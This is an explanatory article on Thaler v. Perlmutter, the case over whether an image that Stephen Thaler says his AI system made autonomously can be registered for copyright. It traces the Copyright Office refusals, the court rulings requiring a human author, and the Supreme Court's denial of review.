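# Thaler v. Perlmutter: the US Supreme Court's refusal to hear the AI art copyright case

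## What did Stephen Thaler try to register, and how does US copyright registration work?

On March 2, 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about whether copyright can protect a picture that no human made. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri, had asked the Court to review a 2025 ruling that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires an author to be human. SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* gives the Court's docket entry as "Petition DENIED", so the 2025 ruling stands.

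### What copyright protects and what registration adds

Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to copy a work, distribute it and make new works from it, such as a film of a novel. For most kinds of work, the owner also controls public performance or display. Copyright leaves ideas, titles and short phrases free for anyone to use. Section 102(a) of the Copyright Act, as reproduced in GovInfo's *Subject matter of copyright*, protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression".

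The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics* defines a work as "original" if a human author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. A work is "fixed" once someone has captured it in a form lasting enough for others to perceive or reproduce. A poem is fixed when the poet writes it down, but an improvised speech isn't fixed if nobody records it. The word "human" comes from the Office. Section 102(a) refers only to "authorship", and the Act doesn't define "author", so Thaler's case depended on how to interpret the undefined term.

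Copyright begins without an application, as soon as a work is fixed (written down or otherwise recorded), and it belongs first to the author. Anyone else who claims to own it must trace the claim back to the author, usually through a signed written transfer or an inheritance. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

The main exception is the work made for hire. When an employee makes something as part of the job, the law treats the employer as its author. The same applies to a commissioned work only if it is one of certain kinds, such as a translation, an atlas or a part of a film, and both sides sign an agreement that it is made for hire. This is how a company can legally be an author. Since a company has no lifespan, the copyright in such a work runs for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends sooner.

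Registration is the Copyright Office's record of a copyright claim. The applicant submits a form, a fee and a copy of the work, and an examiner decides whether copyright can protect the material. The form must name the author, unless the work is anonymous or pseudonymous. If someone other than the author claims the copyright, the form must also briefly state how that person came to own it.

Registration is voluntary, but an owner who wants to enforce a copyright will usually need it. The relevant sections of the statute, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States*, attach three main advantages to it:

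- The owner of a US work generally cannot sue for infringement until the Office has either registered the claim or refused to.
- A certificate that dates from before publication, or from the five years after it, is prima facie evidence: a court will take the copyright as valid, and the facts on the certificate as true, unless the other side shows otherwise.
- An owner who registers before an infringement begins, or within three months of publication, can seek attorney's fees and statutory damages, which are sums that a court may award without proof of the actual loss.

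An applicant who is refused registration can still sue an alleged infringer after notifying the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register can then join the case to defend the refusal. Thaler had no infringer to sue and challenged the refusal itself, but the underlying issue would have been much the same. Judge Beryl Howell's *Memorandum Opinion* (2023) in Thaler's case explains that a registration certificate merely confirms a copyright that has existed since the work's creation. If the Office is right that a work contains nothing copyright can protect, the work never had a copyright. Thaler's challenge therefore also concerned whether anybody could own rights in the picture.

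### The image and the application

The picture is titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". Reuters' *US Supreme Court declines to hear dispute over copyrights for AI-generated material* (2026) describes it as showing train tracks entering a portal, among what look like green and purple plants. Thaler said it was completed in 2012 and first published on May 25, 2016, so it is much older than the image generators that made AI art a popular pastime.

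The Department of Justice later filed the application with the court, and its *Notice of Filing Administrative Record* (2022) reproduces it in full. The application lists the author as "Creativity Machine", Thaler's name for the AI system he built and owned. It describes what the author created as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine" and gives the machine's domicile as the United States. It lists Thaler, with his first name misspelled "Steven", as the copyright claimant.

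Because the claimant and the author were different, the applicant had to explain how the copyright had passed from one to the other, and wrote "Ownership of the machine". The applicant also answered "Yes" when asked whether this was a work made for hire, and a note to the Office requested registration "as a work-for-hire to the owner of the Creativity Machine". These answers rest on two different theories. Under the first, the machine is the author, and its copyright passes to Thaler along with everything else the machine produces. Under the second, Thaler is in the position of an employer, so the law would consider him the author from the outset and there would be no transfer to explain. Both theories require the picture to be a work of authorship.

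Sources disagree on when the application reached the Copyright Office, though the difference does not affect the case. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which Thaler's lawyer Ryan Abbott filed to take the case to the Supreme Court, gives November 3, 2018. The D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the ruling that the justices left in place, gives May 19, 2019. The earlier date is almost certainly right. It appears on the application and in the final decision of the Office's Review Board, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office* quotes at length. The application lists May 19, 2019 as a "Registration Decision Date", and the court probably took its date from there.

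### Three refusals at the Copyright Office

An examiner in the Visual Arts Division first refused registration on August 12, 2019, writing that the work "lacks the human authorship necessary to support a copyright claim" and quoting as evidence the applicant's description of it as "created autonomously by machine". Under what the Office calls the human authorship requirement, copyright protects only what a human authored. The examiner based this requirement on two nineteenth-century Supreme Court decisions, the *Trade-Mark Cases* of 1879 and *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* of 1884, the second of which upheld copyright in a photograph. The examiner did not judge the picture's quality, and noted that neither a work's aesthetic appeal nor the effort behind it counts.

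An applicant who disagrees with a refusal can twice ask the Office to reconsider, first through its Registration Program and then before the Review Board. The Board consists of the Register, the Office's General Counsel (either may send a stand-in) and a third person whom the Register appoints. The Office charged $250 for a first request in 2019 and $700 for a second request by the time Thaler made his.

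In his first request, in September 2019, Abbott agreed that the submission "lacks traditional human authorship" but argued that the rule requiring a human author was unconstitutional and had no support in statute or case law. He said the judges who wrote about the creative powers of the mind in 1879 and 1884 had not been considering AI, so their remarks did not bind the Office on that question. He also argued that the law already accepted authors who were not people, since companies could be authors under the work-made-for-hire rule, and he cited a United Kingdom statute covering computer-generated works with no human author.

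Abbott also argued in the letter that copyright in AI output would make creative machines worth more and so encourage their development. He conceded that AI does not respond to money, but said that the people who build and own it do. He asked for the copyright to go to the machine's owner, because a machine has no legal personality and cannot own property. In the same passage he mentioned that Thaler was also the system's user and programmer, and offered this as a reason why Thaler should *own* the copyright. He did not say that using or programming the machine had made Thaler the picture's author, and much of the later argument in the courts concerned that omission.

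The Registration Program refused again on March 30, 2020. Its letter cited the Compendium, the Office's manual of registration practice, under which the Office will not register the product of a machine that runs "randomly or automatically" without enough creative input from a human author. Abbott had supplied no evidence of such input. On companies, the letter replied that the Office registers a work with an organization as author only if a human being prepared it on the organization's behalf.

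Thaler's second request, on May 27, 2020, made the same argument and repeated the concession. The Review Board decided on February 14, 2022 that Thaler had to either provide evidence that the picture was the product of human authorship or persuade the Office to abandon "a century of copyright jurisprudence", and that he had done neither. The Board said it knew of no US court that had ruled on whether an AI could be an author, but it found that courts had consistently rejected other claims to copyright in non-human expression.

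The Board gave two answers to the work-made-for-hire argument. First, a work made for hire arises from a binding contract, either of employment or of commission, and the Creativity Machine cannot enter into contracts. Second, the doctrine determines who owns a work, not whether copyright protects it. The second answer is stronger because it would hold even if a machine could be treated as an employee.

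### From the Office to the federal courts

A decision of the Review Board is "final agency action", so the applicant has no further appeal inside the Office and may go to court. Thaler sued the Office and Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. He sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions. Under that statute, a court will overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", abuses the agency's discretion or otherwise breaks the law.

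The federal courts have three main levels. According to U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure*, 94 district courts hold trials, establish the facts and apply the law to them. Above them, 13 courts of appeals check whether the court or agency below applied the law correctly. The Supreme Court is at the top and chooses most of its cases. A party who wants a hearing there files a petition for a writ of certiorari, or cert, which is the Court's agreement to review a lower court's decision. A denial leaves that decision in place without endorsing it.

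In a suit against an agency, the district judge holds no trial and, as a rule, finds no facts. As Howell put it, quoting an earlier case, the judge "sits as an appellate tribunal" and should have neither more nor less information than the agency had. In Thaler's case, the record was 37 pages long and consisted of the application, the picture, and the letters between Abbott and the Office. When Thaler began to stress in court his own part in directing the system, Howell held him to what he had told the Office, including his statement that a machine had made the picture autonomously.

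Howell ruled for the Office on August 18, 2023. Thaler appealed to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), and a three-judge panel affirmed the ruling on March 18, 2025. On May 12, the court refused to rehear the case before either the same panel or the full bench. Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court on October 9, 2025, and it denied the petition about five months later.

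### Wholly AI-generated and AI-assisted works

At every stage, the case concerned a wholly AI-generated work, meaning one to which no human made a creative contribution. Most of what people make with AI does not fit that description, at least according to its makers. An AI-assisted work is one that a person made with the help of AI, and copyright may protect some or all of it. The D.C. Circuit distinguished the two. It said the human authorship requirement does not prevent copyright in a work made with AI, so long as the author is the person who "created, operated, or used" the system and not the system itself. It contrasted Thaler's claim with a California decision about films that studios had made with motion-capture software.

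The Copyright Office draws a similar line. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, which urged the Supreme Court to deny Thaler's petition, quotes the Office's distinction between AI as a tool and AI as "a stand-in for human creativity". When AI is used as a tool, the Office compares it to a camera or a guitar pedal. The distinction is clear at the extremes but much harder to apply in between. As Reuters noted, the Office has also refused registration to artists who said they had created images with the help of Midjourney, an image generator, and those artists, unlike Thaler, claimed to be the authors.

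Nobody can tell from looking at "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" which kind of work it is. That depends on how the picture was made, and the Office normally relies on the applicant for that information. Abbott argued against the Office in 2019 that it knew of the machine only because his client had disclosed it, and that a less candid applicant could have entered a human name and met no challenge. He thought the rule therefore rewarded dishonesty. The Office's reliance on applicants also explains why the case stayed so narrow. Because the Review Board accepted Thaler's account that the picture had no human contribution, it declined to decide how much human involvement would have been enough.

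## Why did the courts hold that an author must be human?

Howell ruled for the Copyright Office in August 2023, writing that "human authorship is a bedrock requirement of copyright." She accepted Thaler's argument that copyright law has always adapted to new technology. Section 102(a) covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", so Congress clearly expected new media. But she thought that every protected work had still come from a person's creativity, whatever the tool. Thaler could not point to any case in which a court had recognized copyright in a work that originated with a non-human.

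She began with the text, which requires a work to have an author. Citing two dictionaries, she defined an author as an originator "with the capacity for intellectual, creative, or artistic labor". Someone who believes that a machine can do such labor could accept this definition and still side with Thaler, so her argument relies heavily on the history she gave next. The Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "authors and inventors" in order to promote progress. On her account, the founders expected those rights to encourage individuals to create, and machines need no such encouragement. The Copyright Act of 1909, which the 1976 Act replaced, let a "person" secure copyright for "his work". According to the House report on the 1976 Act, Congress meant to keep the existing standard for an original work of authorship "without change".

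Howell called the 1909 Act unambiguous on this point, but that is an overstatement, because lawyers use "person" for companies as well as people. The 1976 Act also uses the word this way when it treats an employer "or other person for whom the work was prepared" as the author of a work made for hire. Thaler's side had already told the Copyright Office that copyright for machine-made works would encourage the people who build and own the machines. The D.C. Circuit later replied that those people still have a reason to create, because they can claim copyright in works they make with a machine's help.

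### The statute as a whole

On appeal, the D.C. Circuit put less weight on the founders and more on the rest of the Act. Judge Patricia Millett wrote the opinion for a unanimous panel. Thaler had cited a dictionary that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something", but Millett answered that interpreting a statute takes more than "a sympathetic dictionary definition". Congress never defined "author", so she examined the provisions that mention authors to determine what kind of being could satisfy them.

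Six of her seven points concern attributes that people have and machines lack. The table below compares them with how the law treats companies, because Thaler bases his main reply on companies.

| Provision of the Act | Why a machine does not fit | How a company fits |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists | A machine cannot own property | A company can own property |
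| Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years | A machine does not live or die | Works made for hire have a fixed term instead |
| A dead author's spouse, children or grandchildren inherit the right to cancel a transfer | A machine has no family | Works made for hire carry no right to cancel |
| The owner must sign a transfer of copyright | A machine has no signature, nor the legal capacity to give one | Its officers sign for it |
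| Unpublished works get protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile | A machine has neither | It has a legal home |
| The authors of a joint work must intend to merge their contributions | A machine has no mind and intends nothing | The people who act for it have intentions |

Seventh, Millett found that wherever the word "machine" appears in the Act, it refers to something that people use. The Act gives the word the same definition as "device" and "process", and it describes machines as having owners, who may have them serviced or repaired.

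She then tried replacing "author" with "machine" throughout the Act. The Act would then have rules about a machine's "widow", "children", "domicile" and "nationality", and the copyright term would run from the machine's death. "Machine" would also have to mean both the maker of a work and the tool for making it, including in the Act's rules on computer programs.

Millett did not treat any one of these provisions as a test that every author must pass. People with no children or no fixed home can still be authors. She also gave the example of married women in the nineteenth century. Under the doctrine of coverture, they could not own property, including copyrights, but their books could still be protected by copyright. In an 1892 case, the Supreme Court recognized one such woman, a Mrs. Terhune, as the author of an infringed book.

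That example is hard to reconcile with Millett's statement, on the first row of the table, that "an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author under the statute". Mrs. Terhune could not own property, yet she was an author. Millett answered that she was interpreting the current Act, and that its provisions "taken as a whole" make humanity a necessary condition. Because this argument is cumulative, losing one provision would weaken it only slightly, but it is also unclear how much each provision contributes.

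Thaler's lawyer, Abbott, answered this part of the opinion in February 2026, in his last filing before the Supreme Court denied the petition. His *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* called it "unremarkable" that the Act refers to lifespans and heirs. He argued that Congress wrote rules for people because many authors have been people. A rule about widows settles what happens when an author leaves one, but it doesn't mean that every author must be able to leave one. In the petition, he had also argued that Congress knew how to exclude things when it wanted to. He pointed out that Section 102(b), which denies protection to ideas, procedures, discoveries and several other things, does not list the work of non-humans.

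The argument from section 102(b) is the weaker of the two. That section lists what stays free for everyone to use even when it appears in "an original work of authorship", so it applies only once there is an author. The point about widows is fair, and it might be enough to leave the question open if the Act contained only rules for people. But Congress did consider authors who are not people, and it made no arrangements for machines like those it made for works made for hire. It gave those works their own copyright term and excluded them from the right to cancel a transfer, which mostly benefits authors and their families.

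### Companies, "legal entities" and anonymous works

The most obvious objection to Millett's substitution test is that companies fail it too, yet they are authors of works made for hire. If "company" replaces "author" throughout the Act, the provisions on widows, heirs and lifespans make as little sense as they do with "machine". Abbott made corporate authorship central to the petition. He wrote that courts had accepted companies and other non-human authors "without controversy for over a century", and he read the separate rules for works made for hire as proof that Congress had planned for such authors.

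Millett's answer relied on the word "considered" in section 201(b), under which the employer is "considered the author". A human being creates the work, and the law instantly passes the author's rights to whoever hired that person. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that if Congress had thought of companies as authors in the ordinary sense, it would have written that they "are the author". The Department of Justice made the same argument in the Supreme Court and repeated the Review Board's point that a machine cannot enter into the necessary contract. Howell had found minor support in the definition, which refers to work that an employee prepares within the scope of "his or her employment".

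Dennis Crouch, a law professor who writes about intellectual property, had doubts about the court's reasoning. In *Human Authorship Requirement for AI-Generated Works*, Crouch (2025) called Thaler's statutory argument "at least credible". In his view, section 201(b) is meant to give rights to the party that organizes the work, even when someone else carries it out, and the owner of an AI system who runs it for a particular purpose somewhat resembles such a party. He also saw a tension in how the panel read the Act. It insisted that the word "author" repeatedly implies a human being, but then explained corporate authors as a legal fiction. If the law can treat a company as the author of a film, a list of human attributes can't fully define who may be an author.

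The court's two positions are compatible, despite the tension between them. The law can treat a company as the author in order to give it the rights, and still require that a person created the work. Thaler needed a provision that allowed copyright in a work with no human creator. Corporate authorship isn't one, because employees write a company's manuals and draw its cartoons. He also lost on the separate question of whether he could claim the picture as his machine's employer.

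The reply brief contains a better argument about companies. Millett had said that Congress avoided "using the word 'author' by itself to cover non-human entities". Abbott replied that Congress did exactly that in Section 101's definition of a "United States work", the kind whose owner must deal with the Copyright Office before suing. One part of the definition covers works whose authors are "legal entities with headquarters in the United States", and it does not say that these entities are merely "considered" authors. This is the strongest criticism of the opinion that Thaler's side made based on the text.

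It does much less to help Thaler win. Section 201(b) makes the employer the author "for purposes of this title", that is, throughout the Act, so a company with that status can naturally appear as an "author" in section 101 too. The full definition mentions legal entities only in connection with audiovisual works such as films, which people usually make for studios as works for hire. Thaler's side had also conceded to the Office that the Creativity Machine is not a legal entity.

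His other argument from section 101 concerned anonymous works. The Act defines an anonymous work as one "on the copies or phonorecords of which no natural person is identified as author". Crouch, in *"Anonymous Work" and the AI Author Fight*, called it a "textual puzzle" that Congress would define such a category if it assumed that every author must be a natural person. Abbott argued that Congress could easily have limited the category to works by people who hide their names, but had chosen broader words. He added that anonymous works have a fixed copyright term that does not depend on anyone's lifespan.

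But when he quoted the definition, he left out the words about copies and phonorecords (the Act's term for objects such as records and discs). The full definition concerns what appears on the object, so a novel with no name on its title page is anonymous even though somebody wrote it. The rules on duration support this reading. If someone reveals the author's identity before the fixed term runs out, the copyright switches to the usual term of life plus 70 years, which makes sense if there was a person to identify all along. The government's lawyers had made this argument in the appeals court.

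The definition of an anonymous work shows that Congress had the phrase "natural person" available and used it when it meant humans alone. Congress did not use the phrase in section 102(a), where it would have settled the case against Thaler. The D.C. Circuit did not discuss the definition, although Thaler's lawyers had raised it there. In the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice did not discuss the definition or the passage about legal entities either, but it had filed its brief in January, a month before Abbott's reply.

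### What "author" meant in 1976

Millett supported her reading of the text with evidence of how people understood the word "author" when Congress passed the Act. Her earliest evidence was from 1966, when the Register of Copyrights told Congress in an annual report that computers were raising "difficult questions of authorship". To the Register, the crucial question appeared to be whether a work was "basically one of human authorship", with the computer as an assisting instrument. The first edition of the Copyright Office's Compendium, published in 1973, required a work to owe its origin "to a human agent".

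A year later Congress set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) to study how computers and copying machines affected copyright. Several of its meetings before the Act passed dealt with computers. According to the D.C. Circuit, the published summaries don't show any member suggesting that a computer might be an author. CONTU concluded in its 1978 final report that there was "no reasonable basis for considering that a computer in any way contributes authorship". It compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and called it an "inert instrument". When Congress amended the Act's rules on computer programs in 1980, it did not change the provisions on authorship.

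When an agency has given a term a settled meaning and Congress then uses the term in a new statute, judges often presume that Congress adopted that meaning. The court did so here, and Millett thought the inference had "double force" because Congress's own commission had reached the same conclusion as the agency.

The evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. The Department of Justice treated the 1966 report as showing that a work conceived and executed by a machine would be ineligible, but the Register had posed a question and called such questions difficult. The court called the Compendium's contents regulations, but the government's own brief lists the manual under guidance, and Abbott stressed that it lacks the force of law. CONTU's final report came out two years after the 1976 Act, so Congress cannot have relied on it. Millett acknowledged the date and used the report as a record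 of what informed people already thought.

CONTU said that a computer does "only what it is directed to do in the way it is directed". Thaler's argument was that his machine did not work that way. CONTU's finding that computers contributed no authorship is good evidence about the computers of the 1970s, but it leaves open what the commissioners would have said about a machine that did contribute some. At least one commissioner, the law professor Arthur Miller, later addressed this. He wrote in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1993 that if a computer ever became the sole author of an original work, copyright law would be "malleable enough" to accommodate it. Thaler's lawyers quoted him to the appeals court.

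Abbott's best legal authority on this part of the case was *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision about who counts as an "employee" under the 1976 Act. One side argued that Congress, by not defining the word, had silently adopted a line of earlier decisions. The Court refused to read so much into the omission and remarked that "Congress' silence is just that—silence". Thaler's case is similar because the Act doesn't define "author" either, and the government wanted to give the word an earlier meaning. The parallel isn't perfect, because the Court in *Reid* also thought that the text of the Act weighed against the argument from silence. But *Reid* is a good reason not to rest the human authorship requirement on history alone.

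The D.C. Circuit drew a second inference from silence. It suggested that Congress might have acquiesced in what judges had decided, because it has not amended the Act since 1976 to allow AI authors. This inference is even weaker than the first. As Abbott noted, Thaler's was the first published refusal of an AI-generated work, so for most of those years Congress had no such refusal to react to.

Abbott's argument was weaker when he relied on *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court held that courts need not defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. He argued that it would be inconsistent to adopt the Copyright Office's view by presuming that Congress had silently deferred to it. But Millett cited *Loper Bright* herself and said the court was exercising its own judgment. She used the Office's old statements as evidence of what a word meant at a certain time, much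 as she might have used a dictionary from 1976. A judge can find that evidence unpersuasive without relying on *Loper Bright*. And the panel offered it only to reinforce a conclusion it had already reached from the text.

### The older cases

The Supreme Court has never decided whether a machine can be an author. The closest it has come is *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which a lithographic company had copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde. The Constitution lets Congress protect the "writings" of "authors", and the Court had to decide whether a photograph could count as a writing. It held that Congress may protect photographs so far as they represent the "original intellectual conceptions of the author". Sarony's did, because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. The Court contrasted such a picture with a merely mechanical use of the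 camera.

Howell took this to show that human creative control was the key to protecting a new kind of work. She found the same idea in two later decisions. In *Mazer v. Stein* (1954), the Supreme Court described an original work as "the author's tangible expression of his ideas", and in *Goldstein v. California* (1973) it repeated the 1884 case's definition of an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin".

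Abbott answered, much as he had told the Copyright Office, that cases about human authors would naturally discuss authorship in human terms. Nobody in 1884 proposed the camera as the author of the portrait. He stressed instead that the Court had protected a picture even though a mechanical device produced it. The Department of Justice replied that this helps only a person who claims to have made something with a device. It made the same reply to the more recent photography cases in Abbott's petition, none of which involved an attempt to register a work with a camera as its sole author. Both sides can therefore find some support in *Sarony*. It supports the idea that authorship is an exercise of the mind, but it cannot settle whether a machine can be an author, because no party raised that question. Whether someone who writes prompts resembles Sarony at work in his studio is a separate dispute.

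The D.C. Circuit hardly relied on *Sarony*. It cited the case, alongside sound recordings, video and computer programs, as an example of copyright law adapting to new technology, and noted that Congress had directed each change. Congress had added photographs to the copyright statute in 1865, almost twenty years before the Supreme Court upheld the addition. The panel had another reason to leave *Sarony* aside, because that decision was about the Constitution and the panel chose not to say whether the Constitution requires a human author.

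Lower courts had seen stranger claimants than cameras, and their decisions bear more directly on non-human authors:

- *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011) concerned a garden. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighboring states, wrote that "authors of copyrightable works must be human" and held that the garden owed its form to the forces of nature, even if a person had planned where the plants would start.
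- *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997) concerned a book that, according to the parties, contained the words of celestial beings. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, required "some element of human creativity".
- *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) concerned photographs that a crested macaque had taken of itself. The Ninth Circuit held that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act, and reasoned from words such as "widow" and "children", as Millett would seven years later.

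The D.C. Circuit said that the Seventh Circuit had "squarely held" that authors must be human, and that the Ninth had "strongly implied" it. Thaler's lawyers tried to distinguish each case. They argued that the garden was denied copyright because it kept changing and so was never fixed in a lasting form. They also argued that the macaque lost because it had no right to sue, which Howell acknowledged, while Thaler was a man suing on his own behalf.

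*Urantia* is the weakest of the three for the government. The Department of Justice cited it as a rejection of copyright in works by celestial beings, but the book's copyright was valid. Members of a group called the Contact Commission had chosen the questions to put to the beings and had selected and arranged the answers, which the court considered enough human creativity. The court also observed that the copyright laws "do not expressly require 'human' authorship" and that the status of computer-generated works was controversial. It did require that a "worldly entity" create the work, but a computer fits that description.

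Howell found two more cases about writing attributed to supernatural sources. In one, a woman had filled nearly thirty notebooks with words she believed a "Voice" was dictating to her. A New York court upheld the copyright in the resulting book because she and two collaborators had revised and edited the notes. In the other, from 1941, a man said he had transcribed letters from a spirit called Phylos the Thibetan. He sued people for infringement over their use of the spirit's messages, but did not accuse them of taking his own style or arrangement, and he lost.

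None of these cases involved a machine, and a lawyer could distinguish each one from Thaler's. Together, though, they are hard for him to answer. When courts found copyright in a work with a supposedly non-human source, they did so because a person had selected, arranged or edited something. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that his work had no traditional human contribution.

Both judges also considered hypothetical non-human creators. Howell set aside the rights of sentient aliens as "fun conjecture for academics". Millett mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, whose intelligence is comparable to a human's although he "might be worse than ChatGPT at writing poetry". She accepted that people might one day build machines that respond to economic incentives, and thought Congress and the Copyright Office could deal with them if that happened.

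### Originality and the way a work was made

Thaler's remaining arguments were about the picture itself. According to the petition, it would plainly have qualified for copyright if he had made it without a computer. Abbott concluded that the Office was refusing protection purely because of how the picture was made, and he said the Supreme Court had ruled this out in *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands*, a 2017 case about the designs on cheerleading uniforms.

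The Act protects a decorative feature of a useful object, such as a garment, only if the feature is separable from the object's practical function. In *Star Athletica*, the Court held that separability depends on how people perceive the object and the feature, not on the designer's "methods, purposes, and reasons." Abbott conceded that the Court was interpreting specific language about useful articles, but argued that its reasoning applied to any artwork. The Department of Justice answered that a test for separating a design from a garment has no bearing on whether the word "author" can include a machine.

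The government was right about this, and *Star Athletica* is the weakest of Thaler's main authorities. Copyright law cannot ignore how a work came to exist. If two people produce identical drawings, one by tracing an old picture and the other independently, only the second person has made an original work, and a court can tell the drawings apart only by asking what each person did.

Thaler also relied on *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), in which the Supreme Court refused to protect the alphabetical listings in a telephone directory. The Court called originality the "sine qua non", or indispensable condition, of copyright and said the required level of creativity was "extremely low". Abbott accused the Copyright Office of replacing originality with humanity, and Howell had indeed used the same Latin phrase about human creativity. But the argument has the same difficulty, because the test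 for originality looks at what the *author* did, so someone must already know who or what can be an author before applying it. The Office never called Thaler's picture too plain or too derivative, which is the kind of objection *Feist* would have helped him answer.

The same applies to a warning from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, which Abbott quoted at length. In a 1903 case about pictures on a circus poster, Holmes wrote that it would be dangerous for people trained only in law to judge the worth of art. The examiner in Thaler's case had expressly avoided judging the image's artistic worth.

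Abbott also wrote in the petition that nobody disputes that the picture "owes its origin" to Thaler, and that this meets the only statutory requirements. If a court accepted that Thaler was the originator, the picture would have a human author and the argument about machines would be unnecessary. But the Department of Justice did dispute the claim, telling the Supreme Court that Thaler had "expressly disavowed" any creative control over the picture when he tried to register it.

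## Why did no court decide whether Thaler himself was the author?

Thaler began to stress his own part in making the picture only after he sued. In the motion that asked Howell for judgment, his lawyers wrote that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI to create the Work" and that the system operated only at his direction. If a court had accepted this, it might have treated him much like a photographer, without having to ask whether a machine can be an author. But Thaler had given the Copyright Office a different account, and both courts held him to that account.

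### The new argument came too late

Howell could consider only the record the Office had when it refused registration, because an agency does not act arbitrarily by failing to consider something nobody told it. Howell explained that an agency, too, must defend its decision in court with the reasons it gave at the time, not new ones. To rule on Thaler's new claims, she would have had to work out for herself how the picture was made in 2012 from a file in which nobody had described the process.

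Both of Thaler's requests for reconsideration had confirmed the application's account of a picture "autonomously generated by an AI", and Howell found that his new statements "directly contradict the administrative record". More than three years had passed between the application and the Review Board's final decision, and she noted that Thaler had never tried to correct the Office's understanding.

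Howell also wrote that Thaler had consistently told the Office he played no role in creating the picture. That is slightly overstated, because in the first request for reconsideration Abbott described Thaler as the machine's user and programmer, though he did not indicate what Thaler did to produce this image. In the same letter, which the Department of Justice filed with the rest of the record, Abbott asked the Office to recognize the AI as an author. He argued that this would stop people from taking undeserved credit for a machine's work, a practice he thought diminished the achievements of those who create without one. An examiner could hardly have concluded from this letter that Thaler was claiming to be the author.

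The D.C. Circuit treated the omission as a waiver, meaning that Thaler had lost the right to a decision on the argument by not raising it before the Office. To revive the argument, his lawyers first had to show that Howell was wrong about the waiver. *Appellant's Opening Brief* (Abbott and Lamoureux, 2024) stated only one issue for the appeal, whether Howell had erred in deciding that works created by an AI system cannot have copyright. The claim that Thaler himself was the work's author came last among the brief's four theories of ownership, two pages before the conclusion.

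The D.C. Circuit found only one sentence about the waiver in the brief, where the lawyers attributed Howell's conclusion to "a misunderstanding of the record below". Quoting an earlier case, the panel called this a "bare and conclusory assertion" and held that it did not preserve the argument. The rule has a practical purpose, even if it can seem harsh. Unless an appellant explains which part of the record a judge misunderstood, the other side can't respond to the claim and the court can't assess it.

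Thaler's lawyers pressed the point harder in their reply brief. According to the legal news service Law360, they argued that if the machine was neither the author nor an employee, "the only reasonable alternative" was to regard it as the tool through which Thaler had authored the work. This was closer to the argument he needed, but the panel looked to the opening brief to decide which arguments he had preserved. Their reasoning also has a gap, because it assumes that the picture must have an author, and the Copyright Office's position was that it had none.

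In the same brief, the lawyers complained that the Office mischaracterized the record by saying Thaler had conceded that the machine made the picture autonomously. That complaint is hard to accept because the word "autonomously" appears in the application and in both of Abbott's letters.

### The machine as an employee

Two of Thaler's other theories would have given him the copyright even if he had contributed nothing creative to the picture. The first was that the picture was a work made for hire, with the machine as his employee. The Review Board had rejected this because Thaler and the machine had no contract, and because the work-for-hire doctrine determines only who owns a work. Howell relied mainly on the ownership point, writing that the work-for-hire provisions "presuppose that an interest exists to be claimed".

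The D.C. Circuit based its answer on its reading of the word "author". Section 102(a) protects only "original works of authorship", and the panel held that this applies to works made for hire too. A human being must therefore create such a work in the first place, whoever becomes its legal author, so under that reading even a valid contract with the machine would not have helped Thaler.

At the Supreme Court, Abbott asked the justices to treat the machine as an employee "solely for purposes of the Act". He relied on *Horror Inc. v. Miller*, a 2021 decision about the screenplay for *Friday the 13th*, in which a federal appeals court held that "employee" can mean one thing in copyright law and another in labor law. A ruling for Thaler would so not make machines employees for any other purpose. The test for employment in *Reid*, the 1989 case, gives weight to how much the hiring party controls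 the work, and Abbott argued that Thaler easily passed it because he had "total control over the AI itself".

The point about labor law is sound, but the one about control would apply equally to ordinary tools. Courts use the *Reid* test to tell employees from independent contractors, and both are people or firms that someone has hired. A carpenter has total control over a hammer, but that doesn't make the hammer an employee. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Thaler's case, because the more completely he controlled the machine, the less autonomously it made the picture and the less he needed to be its employer to claim authorship.

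### Owning what the machine produces

Thaler's other main theory came from property law. Under the doctrine of accession, the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, such as a cow's calf or a tree's fruit. Abbott traced the rule back to Roman times and gave examples that don't involve living things. When a river gradually deposits soil along its bank, the new land belongs to whoever owns the bank. The Supreme Court has held several times that interest belongs to the owner of the money that earned it. Abbott reasoned that if the Creativity Machine had made a physical painting, Thaler would own the canvas, and that he should own the copyright for the same reason.

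He also cited a sixth-century Irish judgment, sometimes called the first copyright case, in which a king is supposed to have ruled that a copy belongs with the original book, just as a calf belongs with its mother. The Department of Justice pointed instead to section 202 of the Copyright Act, which separates owning a copyright from owning any object that embodies the work, so someone who buys a manuscript doesn't acquire the right to publish it. The government was willing to accept that owning the machine might make Thaler the owner of any physical copies it produced, but said the copyright depended on who the author was.

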